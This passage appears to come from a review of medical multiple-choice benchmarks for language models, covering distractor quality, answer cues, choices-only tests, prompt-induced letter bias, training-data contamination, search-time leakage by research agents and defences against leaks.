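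Balepur and colleagues' ten models averaged 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro. Only part of this drop can be due to MMLU-Pro requiring more knowledge or better reasoning. By the guessing formula, models that score 79% with four options answer 72% of the questions without guessing, and they would score about 75% with ten options. Less guessing therefore explains about four points of the drop. Faulty distractors could explain several more, because a perfect candidate who sees two correct options can only guess which one is in the key. That candidate would average 89% if 22% of questions had this fault and 95% if 10% did.

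Much of the remaining drop may reflect real difficulty, since Wang and colleagues removed the easy questions. They also report that GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4 Turbo grew from about one point on MMLU to nine on MMLU-Pro. Faulty distractors alone would probably have hurt both models about equally. But nobody can tell from the lower score how much harder the questions became. Implausible distractors also make a question look harder without making it harder to guess.

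A cleaner comparison uses the same questions with and without the extra options. In *Turkish MMLU Pro*, Bayram (2026) took 12,000 five-option questions on many subjects and added five options to each, copied from other questions in the same section. A language model chose the five most suitable from a list, and had to choose five even if none were good. On 981 questions that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered in both forms, its score fell from 93.7% with five options to 83.1% with ten. The guessing formula predicts a fall of only 0.8 points.

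GPT-6 Astra chose a borrowed option on 102 of the 115 questions it no longer answered correctly. Many of those options were probably correct. The score fell by 24.4 points on questions that seemed to have a negative stem, such as "Which of the following is not...?", and by 5.9 points on the others. When the stem is negative, a borrowed option can be a second correct answer. Suppose a medical question asks which of these does not raise the risk of gout, and the key is losartan. "Wearing contact lenses", borrowed from a question about eye infections, is then also correct. Bayram changed the order of the options as well, which could account for a little of the fall. Bayram does not propose using the scores to rank models.

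For MedXpertQA's ten-option text questions, Zuo and colleagues kept the correct answer and at least two of the original wrong options, then had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the rest. The human score of 42.6%, however, comes from people who answered the questions in their original form. Zuo and colleagues assume the changes would hardly affect this score because the clinical content stayed the same. But if the originals had five options, fewer lucky guesses alone would lower it to about 35% under the guessing formula. OpenAI's o1 scored 44.7% on a sample of the ten-option questions, so its lead over these people was probably larger than the published two points.

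### Distractors for a question about an article

Questions about a research article need some wrong options that are true in general but false of the study, because a model that answers from memory may choose them.

In an invented trial, 1,000 people over 75 received a blood-pressure drug and 1,000 received a placebo. The drug group had 40 hospital admissions for heart failure, and the placebo group had 70. The question is "Which of these did the drug reduce in this trial?", and the correct answer is "Hospital admissions for heart failure".

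One way to find distractors is to sample terms related to heart failure, much as Sileo and colleagues did. This might produce stroke, pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) and pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart). *EpiQAL* (2026), a benchmark of questions about epidemiology articles, instead requires each distractor to be a fact from the passage that does not answer the question. It should also belong to the same category as the correct answer and match its style and length, so that its form does not give it away. For the invented trial, this could produce stroke, heart attack and fractures after a fall.

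| Distractor | Method | What the article reports | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | Both | 31 with the drug, 33 with placebo | Attracts anyone who answers from general knowledge |
| Pulmonary oedema | Related terms | Not counted separately | May be correct, since heart failure often causes it |
| Pericarditis | Related terms | Not mentioned | Attracts almost nobody |
| Heart attack | Facts from the article | 25 with the drug, 24 with placebo | Attracts anyone who answers from general knowledge |
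| Fractures after a fall | Facts from the article | 52 with the drug, 36 with placebo | Attracts readers who confuse the two groups |

"Stroke" is the best distractor here. Blood-pressure drugs do prevent strokes, so a model without the article could plausibly choose it, but a careful reader can see that this trial found no real difference. Without the words "in this trial", "stroke" would be a correct answer.

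The related terms also include both kinds of faulty distractor that the judges found in MMLU-Pro, one that may be correct and one that is implausible. A specialist would have to replace pulmonary oedema and pericarditis. The distractors from the article are safer because the reviewer can check each one against a reported result.

A doctor who has not read the article could still rule out fractures, since blood-pressure drugs can cause dizziness and falls. A guess among the remaining three answers would then be right one time in three. If the trial had also measured dementia and found no difference, "dementia" would be a better wrong option than fractures, because lowering blood pressure might prevent it.

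## Cues that give the answer away

A distractor can be plausible and clearly wrong, and still give the answer away because its wording differs from the key's. Examiners must be able to defend the key if a candidate appeals, so they tend to phrase it more carefully than the other options. Students learn to look for such differences, and language models can presumably learn to use them from the many exam questions in their training data.

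### The main cues

| Cue | Example | What a candidate can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Longest option | For a sprained ankle: "Surgery", "Antibiotics", "Bed rest", "Ice, a compression bandage and an early return to gentle movement" | The writer added detail to make the key fully correct |
| Absolute words | "Children with asthma never need steroids" | A single exception would make this false, so it is probably a distractor |
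| Words repeated from the stem | The stem mentions a tender thyroid gland, and only "Subacute thyroiditis" contains "thyroid" | The writer had the key in mind when describing the patient |
| Grammatical mismatch | The stem ends "The most likely diagnosis is an", and only "ectopic pregnancy" begins with a vowel | The other options do not complete the sentence |
| Paired opposites | For new type 1 diabetes: "Weight gain", "Weight loss", "Deafness", "Joint swelling" | One of the pair is probably right, so a guess succeeds half the time |
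| Uneven key positions | The key is C in 40 of a paper's 100 four-option questions | C is the best guess when in doubt |

In the last example, a candidate who knows 60 of the 100 answers and chooses C for the other 40 can expect to gain 16 marks from those 40, compared with 10 from guessing at random.

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list several dozen cues and suggest a remedy for each. These include a lone diagnosis among three treatments, and an option that covers another, as "pneumonia" covers "right lower-lobe pneumonia". They treat each cue as a possible flaw to check, because a detail that gives away the answer to one question may be essential to another. Some apparent cues also arise by chance. Even if length were unrelated to correctness, the correct answer would be the longest option in about a quarter of four-option questions.

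### A cued question and its repair

This invented question has three cues:

> A 24-year-old woman develops hives, wheezing and low blood pressure minutes after a wasp sting. The first treatment should be an
>
> A. antihistamine tablet only
> B. intramuscular injection of adrenaline, repeated after five minutes if she does not improve
> C. steroid injection in all cases
> D. salbutamol inhaler only

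Only A and B can follow "an". The word "only" counts against A, and B is by far the longest option. A candidate who has never heard of anaphylaxis, the severe allergic reaction described here, can therefore find the key. A repaired version could read:

> A 24-year-old woman develops hives, wheezing and low blood pressure minutes after a wasp sting. Which treatment should she receive first?
>
> A. Adrenaline, injected into a muscle
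> B. Chlorphenamine, injected into a vein
> C. Hydrocortisone, injected into a vein
> D. Salbutamol, inhaled through a nebuliser

Each option is now a drug and a route, and the key is the shortest of the four. The options are in alphabetical order, so the writer's habits don't affect the key's position. The distractors are also better, because doctors give all three drugs to some patients with anaphylaxis, though not as the first treatment.

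A doctor could still answer the repaired question without its stem, using medical knowledge rather than a flaw in the wording. These four drugs appear together mainly in the treatment of severe allergic reactions, where adrenaline is given first.

### The choices-only test

In a choices-only test, researchers give a model the options without the stem and compare its accuracy with chance. On a set the size of MedQA's US test, with 1,273 four-option questions, guessing would score above 27.4% only about one time in forty. A higher score is good evidence that the options contain information about the correct answer. But the model might have used a cue in the wording, or might have inferred the missing question and answered it.

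*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested whether language models could answer multiple-choice questions when they saw only the options. According to Lasik and colleagues, the models beat a simple baseline in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 33 percentage points. Memorisation and a general preference for certain answers could not fully explain this. The models also compared the options with one another, and could sometimes infer a plausible question from them.

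Balepur and colleagues' toolkit, BenchMarker, builds on that finding. It gives three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) only the options and has them reason step by step, choose an answer and then guess the question. A judge model compares the guessed question with the real one. BenchMarker reports a cue only if the models chose the key and their guessed question does not match, and it decides by majority vote.

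One of the team's examples has the options styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might rely on a cue and choose the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might infer that the question is about recycling and choose the can because it is the only item people commonly recycle.

On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the models chose the right answer from the options alone on 83% of questions, but BenchMarker found a cue in only 6%. On most of the others, the models had guessed a question close to the real one. Earlier researchers had taken high accuracy from the options alone as evidence of badly made questions. For TruthfulQA, that would have greatly overestimated how many questions were badly made.

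The 6% figure is uncertain. GPT-5, the best judge, agreed with human labels on 82% of a validation set (κ = 0.61), while always answering "no cue" would have agreed on 64%. A model could also choose an option because of a cue and then invent a question to fit it. If the invented question matched the real one, BenchMarker would miss the cue. The model might instead remember the question from its training data, which would be a sign of leakage, not inference.

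TruthfulQA's questions are also unusually easy to infer from their options, because many of the options are full sentences. An option about watermelon seeds passing through the digestive system leaves little doubt about the question, while a list of four drug names reveals less. BenchMarker found cues to the answer in 12% of MMLU's exam questions and in 31% of HellaSwag's questions, which are partly machine-written.

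These cues had little visible effect on scores when models saw the whole question. Ten models averaged 77% both on questions with cues and on those without, and removing the cued questions did not change the models' ranking. This may be because strong models can already answer most of these questions without a hint.

Inferring the question from the options alone is a bigger problem in a medical exam than in a general quiz. The stem usually describes a patient, to test whether the candidate can interpret the history and test results. A model that infers "which drug comes first in anaphylaxis?" and answers it correctly has shown that it knows the treatment, but not that it would recognise anaphylaxis in a woman with a wasp sting. A high choices-only score should therefore worry a benchmark maker even if every option is well written.

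### How much cues matter in medical image questions

The most detailed medical evidence concerns questions with images. Wang and colleagues tested models on 7,706 questions from six datasets, withholding different parts of each question. They also built MedQA-MM, a set of 1,000 questions meant to have fewer cues. The first column of scores shows averages over 13 set-ups of openly available models.

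| What the model saw | Six datasets | MedQA-MM |
|---|---|---|
| Image, question text and options | 62.6% | 26.6% |
| Question text and options | 54.0% | 5.2% |
| Image and options | 43.8% | 28.5% |
| Options only | 29.7% | 12.3% |
| Chance | About 22% | Between 20% and 26% |

On the six datasets, models given only the answer options scored about eight points above guessing. Adding the question text raised scores far more, to 54%, only nine points below models that also had the image. A high score on these datasets is therefore weak evidence that a model can read medical images. Much of the text-only score may reflect sound clinical reasoning, since a good case history often points to the diagnosis.

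An ordinary model may not use all the information about the answer that the options contain. To find out how much there is, the team trained a small model on hundreds of thousands of other questions to guess the answer from only the options and the name of the dataset. It scored 38% overall and 58% on MedThinkVQA, a set of radiology cases with five options each. On the image questions from MedXpertQA, it scored only 26%, against 20% by chance.

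The researchers measured the effect of particular cues by having GPT-5.4 make small edits to the options while keeping the same key. For the length cue, it lengthened one or two distractors, for example by spelling out an abbreviation, until at least one was longer than the key. For absolute words, it replaced terms such as "only" and "never" in distractors. A third set of edits covered questions where the key stood out by stating a location, source or direction. Seventeen model set-ups then answered both the original and edited versions 20 times.

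| Cue removed | Questions | Average change in accuracy | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key longer than every distractor | 306 | −6.6 points | −1.8 to −10.7 |
| Key marked by a location, source or direction | 101 | −4.8 points | −0.1 to −8.1 |
| Absolute words in distractors | 101 | −3.5 points | −1.0 to −7.1 |

The researchers checked in two ways whether the edits had lowered accuracy by making distractors more nearly correct. Medical experts reviewed 150 of the edited questions and found 142 valid and eight with minor problems. The researchers also tried the reverse edit, shortening the key and leaving the distractors alone, and models that saw only the options then chose the key 6.8 points less often. The change was only 0.3 points on 21 questions whose wording had stayed the same. Length itself therefore seems to make these models more likely to choose an option.

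The effect is small for good models. GPT-5.4 had the highest accuracy with full questions, and none of its three changes was clearly different from zero. The largest drop, 10.7 points, was for Qwen3.5-2B, a very small model.

The length cue also helps only where the key is the longest option unusually often. In MedThinkVQA, the key was longer than every other option in 38% of questions, nearly twice the 20% that chance could explain. The figure was 22% both in the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s image quiz, where choosing the longest option would hardly beat guessing, and across all six datasets. If removing the cue always lowered scores by 6.6 points on questions that have it, removing it everywhere would lower the average score by only about 1.4 points.

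Text in an image can also give the answer away. One question shows an abdominal X-ray and asks the candidate to identify a foreign body. The correct answer is a filter in the inferior vena cava, the large vein that returns blood from the lower body, and the image contains the word "OPTEASE", a brand of such filters. A model can get the answer from the brand name without recognising the filter's shape. The audit found 65 questions in which text in the image revealed or strongly suggested the answer.

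Arrows and circles that point to the abnormality are much more common, but models did not depend on them heavily. Erasing these marks from 200 questions barely changed GPT-5.4's accuracy (−0.05 points) but lowered GPT-5.4-mini's by 3.6 points.

### Why MedQA-MM's scores are below chance

Cue removal cannot explain MedQA-MM's low scores without the image. A model with no useful information should still score between 20% and 26% by guessing, so a model that scores 5.2% must be choosing wrong options systematically.

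The most likely explanation is that the team selected questions partly by how models had answered them. MedQA-MM contains 23% of the 4,432 questions in its three source datasets. Wang and colleagues say the selection included "difficulty and visual-dependence scoring" but do not give the exact rule. A natural way to score visual dependence is to discard questions that models answer correctly without the image.

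Suppose a model knows nothing about 1,000 five-option questions but consistently prefers one option in each. It will get about 200 right. If researchers discard those 200, the model will score 0% on the remaining 800, even though the questions themselves are unchanged. A model with unrelated preferences would still score about 20%. Related models tend to share preferences, so they would probably score somewhere in between, as the tested models did.

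Misleading stems could produce the same pattern. If the history suggests a common disease and the image shows a rare one, a model without the image will reliably choose the common one. A question like that is a good test of image reading. But GPT-5.6 Sol examined 300 wrong answers that models had given to MedQA-MM questions and classified only 32 as cases where the stem had overridden the image. Medical experts agreed with 92 of the 100 classifications they checked. Misleading stems are therefore probably a smaller part of the explanation.

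Selecting questions that models answer wrongly also collects faulty questions, as with the hard subsets earlier. In a separate review of 70 errors, the experts most often blamed the question or its data (29 cases), followed by faulty reasoning (21) and misread images (15). Even with the image and the full text, models scored only 26.6%, barely above chance. The best check would be to test models from families that had no part in the selection on MedQA-MM. If their text-only score rose to about 20%, that would confirm that selection explains the current lower score.

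### Questions about an organ that does not exist

In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (2025), Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues tried to measure exam technique separately from medical knowledge by inventing an organ, the Glianorex. A physician wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the account into a textbook of about 35,000 words, then wrote four-option questions about it, 488 in total. They also translated the questions into French. The models tested had no access to the textbooks.

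The language models averaged 63.8%. Two physicians who had recently taken at least one part of the USMLE answered 100 of the English questions and scored 27% each, about what guessing would give. They said they had to guess because many questions depended on recalling invented terms.

The researchers then gave one model, DeepSeek-V3, only the answer options. It scored 46.5%, compared with 70.1% when it also had the stems, so the options alone account for nearly half of its advantage over guessing. Option length does not seem to explain this, since the options DeepSeek chose were not significantly longer or shorter than the others.

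DeepSeek's written reasoning suggests other methods. It sometimes included the claim that a very specific answer is often correct when the other choices are generic, and once justified an option as the most "constructed". The model also applied facts about real autoimmune diseases to the invented one, which sometimes worked. In other cases it made up facts about the Glianorex. These explanations may not describe how the model reached its answers, because prompting it to reason first hardly changed its score (70.3%).

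Training on real exam questions also appeared to help. Two models built from Mistral-7B and trained on medical multiple-choice questions did better than Mistral-7B itself in English, though not in French. Detailed medical knowledge should be of little use in answering questions about an organ that does not exist, so part of the gain probably came from exam technique.

The main difficulty with the experiment is that language models wrote the questions. A model writing from a textbook section may give the correct answer a specific, coherent phrase and the distractors vaguer ones. Other models, trained on similar text, may detect this difference more easily than a person would. The score would then partly measure how well models detect patterns in model-written text.

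As precautions, Griot and colleagues used two models to write the questions, balanced the position of the correct answer, varied the patients' ages and sexes, and had people check samples. The physicians rated the sampled questions close to 7 out of 7 for quality. But using two models cannot remove a pattern that both produce. The researchers also argue that leftover biases are unlikely to explain the whole gap because the physicians scored so low. This is weak evidence, since physicians would also score low if the questions contained cues that models can use but people miss.

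The image questions offer a rough comparison, because most of them came from human examiners, journals and textbooks. With the options alone, GPT-5.4 scored about 10 points above chance on them, while DeepSeek scored 21.5 points above chance on the Glianorex questions. The models and subjects differ, but the gap suggests that machine authorship explains a substantial part of the 64%. Measuring how much would require a control set of questions that physicians wrote from the same textbooks, given to the same models. If the average stayed near 64%, machine authorship would matter little, but a fall to 35% would mean that most of the original result came from how the questions were written.

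The study shows that a model can do well on multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject, but it is a poor guide to how many marks a model would gain from exam technique on MedQA or a state exam.

### Cues in the instructions

Researchers can also add a cue through the prompt. When Grzybowski and colleagues tested models on the Polish exams, their instructions included a sample answer to show the required format. Lasik and colleagues compared the letters that models chose with the distribution of correct letters in the answer keys, and found that models favoured the letter in the sample. The order in which the instructions listed the letters also seemed to affect the answers.

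In June 2026 they reported results from a simpler instruction with no sample answer. Where possible, they also used *constrained generation*, which prevents a model from producing anything except the permitted letters. They ran 21 models on the original questions under both methods. These are the average scores for some of them:

| Model | Old method | New method | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron3-70B | 16.8% | 55.8% | +38.9 |
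| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.9% | 63.1% | +20.2 |
| PLLuM-70B-Instruct | 39.4% | 57.1% | +17.7 |
| Bielik-11B | 55.0% | 55.8% | +0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 75.8% | 75.1% | −0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 41.8% | −1.4 |

(Some changes differ by 0.1 from the scores shown because of rounding.)

Meditron3 is a medical model, but its score under the old method made it look as if it knew almost no medicine. Of two Polish models, PLLuM-70B was nearly 16 points behind Bielik-11B under the old method and slightly ahead under the new one.

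The sample answer probably explains only part of Meditron3's low score. These exams have five options, so a model that always copied the sample letter would score about 20% if the keys were evenly spread. Meditron3 scored lower, which suggests that it also gave many answers the marking program could not read. Constrained generation would fix those even if the sample answer had stayed in the prompt. Lasik and colleagues removed the sample answer and introduced constrained generation at the same time, so we cannot tell from their results how much each change mattered. Testing the old prompt with constrained generation, and the new prompt without it, would separate the two effects.

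Models can also show such biases without a sample answer. *Selection bias* means tending to choose a particular letter whatever the option contains, and *positional bias* means being sensitive to the order of the options. A researcher can check for both by asking each question several times and moving the options along one place each time. With five options, five versions put the key in every position once. A model that can answer the question should choose the same text each time, while one that always chooses C will be right only when the key is there. Averaging over the five versions cancels any advantage from uneven key positions, but it takes five times as many model runs.

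## How questions and articles leak into models

A model that has seen a question and its key can choose the right option without medical knowledge or answer cues. It may have learned them from its training data (*training contamination*) or found them on a web page during the test (*search-time leakage*). The effect on the score depends on exactly what the model has seen.

### What can leak

Bonzi and colleagues' example question from CareMedEval is about an Argentine trial of convalescent plasma, which is blood plasma from people who have recovered from Covid-19. Test-takers must choose the study's main limitation from five options: the 2:1 randomisation, the choice of primary endpoint, the number of patients, the amount of antibodies in the plasma, and the trial's location in Argentina. Several kinds of leaked material could help a model answer the question.

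| What leaked | How it could raise the score | Help with a new question about the same trial |
|---|---|---|
| The question without its key | Very little | None |
| The key | The model repeats the recorded answer | None |
| The explanation | The model also learns why the answer is right, so it can handle a reworded version | Some |
| The source article | The model can answer without the text, and the paper may discuss its own limitations | A lot |
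| Commentary on the article | A published letter or review may name the weakness the examiner had in mind | A lot, if the question is about weaknesses |

A model that has memorized the answer key can get full marks without being able to read a trial, but one that has memorized only the article must still identify which weakness matters most. CareMedEval's main test supplies the article, so having memorized it should help little. Memorization of the article matters more when researchers withhold it to see whether a question requires it, or when they use the score to predict how well a model would appraise a new paper.

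A maintainer can still write new questions about a well-known article, but a question is of little further use once its answer has leaked.

Published commentary is harder to classify, because a model that repeats an expert's criticism of a trial will seem to have read the trial critically. This could affect many of CareMedEval's questions on limitations.

*Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that in PubMedQA, the conclusion of each abstract, which the test withholds, determines the label. A model that has memorized the whole abstract therefore has the answer. MedQA and MedMCQA questions do not come from particular research articles, so they cannot leak in this way.

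### Routes into training data

Exam boards publish some questions themselves, as the Polish centre does with its past papers and answer keys. Study websites publish practice questions, and students copy questions onto flashcard and homework sites. Flashcards are particularly harmful leaks because they put the question and answer side by side. Practice questions also appear on social media, where Medbullets posted them on Twitter between April 2022 and December 2023.

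Once researchers turn the questions into a dataset, copies appear on Hugging Face and GitHub, where developers share data and code. Research papers also print questions as examples. This is one reason even recent, difficult sets such as MedXpertQA have leaked.

Developers also deliberately train models on the portion of a benchmark meant for training. According to *An Empirical Study of Development-Tuned Representation Sensitivity for Medical QA Data Selection* (2026), Google used the training portions of MedMCQA, PubMedQA and two other medical sets in MedGemma's later training. This is legitimate, but it gives MedGemma practice at those tests, so comparing it with a model that had none is not quite fair.

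Training data pooled from public question sets can include benchmark test questions. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) pooled several such sets to train open medical models, then removed 4,113 of the 216,285 entries that matched questions in the benchmarks they planned to use. Exactly 1,000 of the removed entries matched PubMedQA. Its expert-labelled set has 1,000 questions, so the pool probably contained all of them, including the 500 test questions. Another 58 entries matched MedXpertQA, which was not one of the pooled datasets, so they must have come in through another dataset.

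Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues (2026), in *MedPsy*, found the same kind of overlap even though they used only the public training portions of existing datasets, together with synthetic questions. Some of MedQA's training questions were in MedXpertQA's test set, and some of MedMCQA's were in the test set of AfriMed-QA, which covers medicine in Africa. Of the 14,223 test questions, 157 matched something in their training data, and 125 of those were among the 1,089 health questions from MMLU. The matches may be concentrated there because some of the synthetic training questions came from collections with the same names as MMLU subjects, such as "college_medicine". Removing all 157 questions changed each model's average score by less than half a point.

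Test questions can also repeat training questions from the same dataset. In MedExpQA, a small set of exam questions with explanations, four of the 125 test questions repeated the wording of questions available for training.

Synthetic questions are not always new. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues showed an OpenAI model five example questions at a time and told it to write a new one without copying. Of the 214,648 questions it wrote, 59 still matched a benchmark. This is very few, but a developer who doesn't check synthetic questions for leakage would miss them.

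Translations are harder to detect. Most filters search for identical runs of words, so a filter that has only the French text of CareMedEval would miss an English version in the training data. Keeping CareMedEval out of a model therefore requires filtering for its machine translation as well.

### New datasets made from old questions

A dataset's publication date is a poor indicator of how old its questions are. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *MedPRMBench* from questions in seven older datasets, including MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and MedXpertQA. They paired each question with a correct worked solution and one containing deliberate errors, and a model has to identify the wrong steps.

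MedPRMBench keeps MedQA's and MedMCQA's original training questions out of its test set. A final check of the wording found nine training questions that also appeared in the test set, and removing them left 6,870 questions for training and 6,500 for testing. However, the rules allow training questions from the other five datasets to move into the test set if it would otherwise be too small. A model properly trained on PubMedQA's training questions could therefore be tested on some of the same questions in MedPRMBench.

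Knowing the original answer key helps a model less when it is checking a worked solution than when it is taking an ordinary exam, because a solution can contain an error and still reach the right diagnosis. In one example, the faulty solution includes a made-up blood-test result but correctly identifies the patient's tumour. Remembering a published explanation may help more, since the model can compare the solution's steps with it.

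*MExAS*, by Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026), tests how thoroughly AI agents search large collections of documents. For one of its ten tasks, the researchers turned questions from MedQA, MedMCQA, MMLU and an error-detection dataset into 4,676 short clinical texts. The agent has to find the 189 that contain a medical error. Many of these are wrong answer options rewritten as statements, so an agent that remembers the answer keys could recognise them without medical reasoning. The researchers blocked internet access during the test so that agents could not look up the original questions, but an agent could still remember them.

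### Why article-based exams are hard to protect

Examiners who test critical reading need real studies worth appraising, so they tend to choose clinical studies from peer-reviewed journals. Other researchers cite, summarise and criticise these same papers online. CareMedEval's papers date from 2007 to 2023, so most of them are very likely in the training data of a model released in 2026.

The mock exams were at first more exposed than the official ones because their corrections were already on a public website. The dataset's copy on GitHub also includes keys to the official questions, which has since removed much of this difference.

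Examiners could use an unpublished manuscript instead, but they would need the authors' permission and would lose the assurance of peer review. A more obscure published paper would at least have attracted less commentary.

### Leaks during web searches

A *deep research agent* is a language model that searches the web repeatedly, opens pages and reasons about what it finds before answering. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (June 2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured how often such agents find the test itself. They used five sets of medical questions and HLE-149, a set of 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general benchmark. Most of the experiments used Tongyi DeepResearch, an openly available agent that records every search and page it opens.

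The researchers looked for three kinds of leak:

- **A suspicious address in the search results.** A program looked for sites such as Hugging Face, GitHub, Quizlet, Course Hero and Scribd, for the names of the datasets, and for words such as "quiz", "question" and "test".
- **The question without its answer.** The program measured the longest run of text that an opened page shared with the question, as a share of the question's length.
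- **The question with its answer.** Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judged whether the page contained long stretches of the exact question and stated the correct answer alongside. A similar case with a different age or laboratory value did not count.

A suspicious web address is weak evidence of a leak. The list cannot include every site with exam questions, and "test" could also match a page about blood tests. The program flagged an address for 32% of MedQA questions, and the agent did worse on these (88.0%) than on the others (92.8%), perhaps because it searches longer when a question is hard. DeepSeek's judgements about answers are more reliable. People who checked the MedQA cases it flagged agreed with about 95% of them. On a sample of Medbullets questions, DeepSeek found 83% of the leaks with no false alarms.

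The table shows how often Tongyi DeepResearch opened a page that contained the answer, and how it scored. The last column is calculated from the study's results for each group of questions.

| Dataset | Questions | Answer found | Score, search off | Score, search on | Search on, leaked questions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA (longer half) | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 72.5% | 87.3% | 84.7% |
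| MMLU medical (longer half) | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 92.0% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 73.2% | 76.2% | 75.8% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 89.0% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 15.4% | 24.8% | 23.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 28.4% | 40.6% | 40.3% |

Search raised the agent's MedMCQA score by almost 15 points. If the leaked questions were otherwise as hard as the rest, the leaked answers account for only about two and a half of those points. They could account for more, because the agent may have found answers mainly to questions it was otherwise likely to get wrong. Comparing its results on the 507 leaked questions with search on and off would show how much the leaked answers contributed.

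Wang and colleagues estimate score inflation of up to 4% on HLE-149. That figure appears to be the gap between the agent's overall score and its score on questions with no suspicious addresses. The agent found answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could have raised its score by two percentage points at most.

The agent sometimes found the answer but still responded incorrectly. It was right on 33 of the 34 leaked MedQA questions but only 17 of the 23 leaked MedXpertQA questions. Websites sometimes list the options in a different order, so the agent could copy the wrong letter at first. It often corrected itself after another step or two, so shuffling the options offers little protection.

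Commercial agents varied much more. On the first 100 MedQA questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks could not have raised its score much. Step Deep Research found answers for nine questions. Valyu, which appears to search curated sources such as PubMed, found none. But when the researchers gave Valyu 100 questions from PubMedQA, whose source articles are in PubMed, 78 leaked according to the paper's main text, or 65 according to its appendix.

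### Defences and their costs

| Defence | Main cost | Once the questions are public |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld keys | Maintainers must score every model, and outsiders cannot check the keys | Weak, because others can find or work out the answers |
| Private test set | The same, and outsiders cannot see the questions either | No longer works |
| New exam sittings | Few new questions each year | Works for models trained before the sitting |
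| Articles newer than the training data | Experts must keep writing questions | Works until developers train newer models |
| Marker strings | Almost none | Works on intact copies, if developers look for them |
| Filtering the training data | Work for every developer | Works, but misses translations and rewording |
| Blocked pages or a closed library | Agents lose useful sources too | Works against searching, but not against memory |

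MedMCQA's makers never released the answers to its test questions, so researchers have reported scores on the development set, which has public answers. *Med42* (2024) did this, as did Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues two years later. A published "MedMCQA score" is therefore often a development-set score. Withholding the test answers would give limited protection anyway, since the questions come from past exam papers and Indian study websites may well have the answers.

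**Private test sets.** Buonocore and colleagues tested 37 models on Italian questions that were unpublished at the time. The best model, GPT-4o, answered 91.3% correctly, which is good evidence that a model can score highly on medical exams without having seen the questions. However, 966 of the questions came from admission tests held between 2017 and 2023, and candidates could have posted some from memory. Researchers who send a private test set to a company's model over the internet also have to trust the company not to train on it.

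**New exam sittings.** A new exam may contain many old questions. In each Polish medical final, only about 60 of the 200 questions come from outside the public pool. The French article exam produces even fewer, at most 30 a year. A score of 80% on 60 questions has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

In *LiveClin*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) write questions about recent peer-reviewed case reports and replace the questions twice a year. The current version has 6,605 questions on 1,407 reports, and 239 physicians took part. *LiveMedBench* (2026) uses cases from online medical discussions. The 38 models tested on it did worse on cases dated after their training ended, although newer cases may also have been harder.

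Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend combining a private set with dated releases of new questions, and reporting a separate score for questions released after a model's training. That score requires an accurate training date, and developers may add newer text in later rounds of training. For article-based questions, the date of the first public version also matters, because a trial's results may appear in a preprint or at a conference months before the journal publishes them. An agent with web access can find even a new article.

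**Marker strings.** A dataset's maintainer can put a long random string in every file and ask developers not to train on any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, it was almost certainly trained on one of the files. But this method misses questions that students copy onto flashcards without the string, and the original exam papers, which never had one.

**Filtering.** Developers can instead search their training data for the benchmark questions. The *Fisher-Guided* study dropped any article that shared 13 consecutive words or word fragments with a question, its context or its answer. Requiring a shorter match catches more copies but also flags more text that wasn't copied. Two unrelated cases can both begin with the nine words "A 45-year-old man comes to the physician because of". Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues therefore used a match of eight words or fragments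 only to find possible copies, then compared each one with the whole question, which also catches lightly reworded copies.

Blocking only Hugging Face would still let agents reach the study and flashcard sites. Wang and colleagues prefer a closed library in which every agent searches the same documents, and they want companies to publish their agents' searches so that others can check for leaks. They also suggest that dataset hosts require users to register and agree not to redistribute the questions. Even a closed library can leak, because Valyu's results show that a reputable medical collection can contain the answers. A library for testing agents on PubMedQA would have to leave out the source articles and any later reviews that report their conclusions.

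## Testing for leakage and measuring its effect

AI companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers usually have to look for indirect signs that a model was trained on a test's questions. They can check whether the questions are online, or whether the model responds as if it had encountered them before. They need a separate comparison to find out whether training on the questions raised the model's score, because it doesn't always gain the model a mark.

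| Method | What the researcher needs | Result | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Question and key | Share of questions with a copy online | Search tools miss copies, and a copy online may not be in the training data |
| Completing a truncated question | First half of the question | Similarity between the model's ending and the real one | A model may know a question without being able to recite it |
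| Data Contamination Quiz | Question and several altered versions | Estimated share of questions the model recognises | The original may simply read more naturally |
| Order test | Dataset file and the probabilities the model gives to text | A p-value for the whole dataset | Many files group similar questions together |
| Comparing exam years | Dated exams and the model's training cutoff | Change in accuracy | Exams vary in difficulty and reuse old questions |
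| Rebuilding a question | Answer options only | Share of questions rebuilt | The options may reveal the subject |

### Searching the web for copies

BenchMarker, the toolkit that Balepur and colleagues built to audit benchmarks, sends a question's stem and keyed answer to Google's automated search service. GPT-5 then reads the results and flags the question if a page contains it in the same or nearly the same words. A page that only explains the relevant fact does not count.

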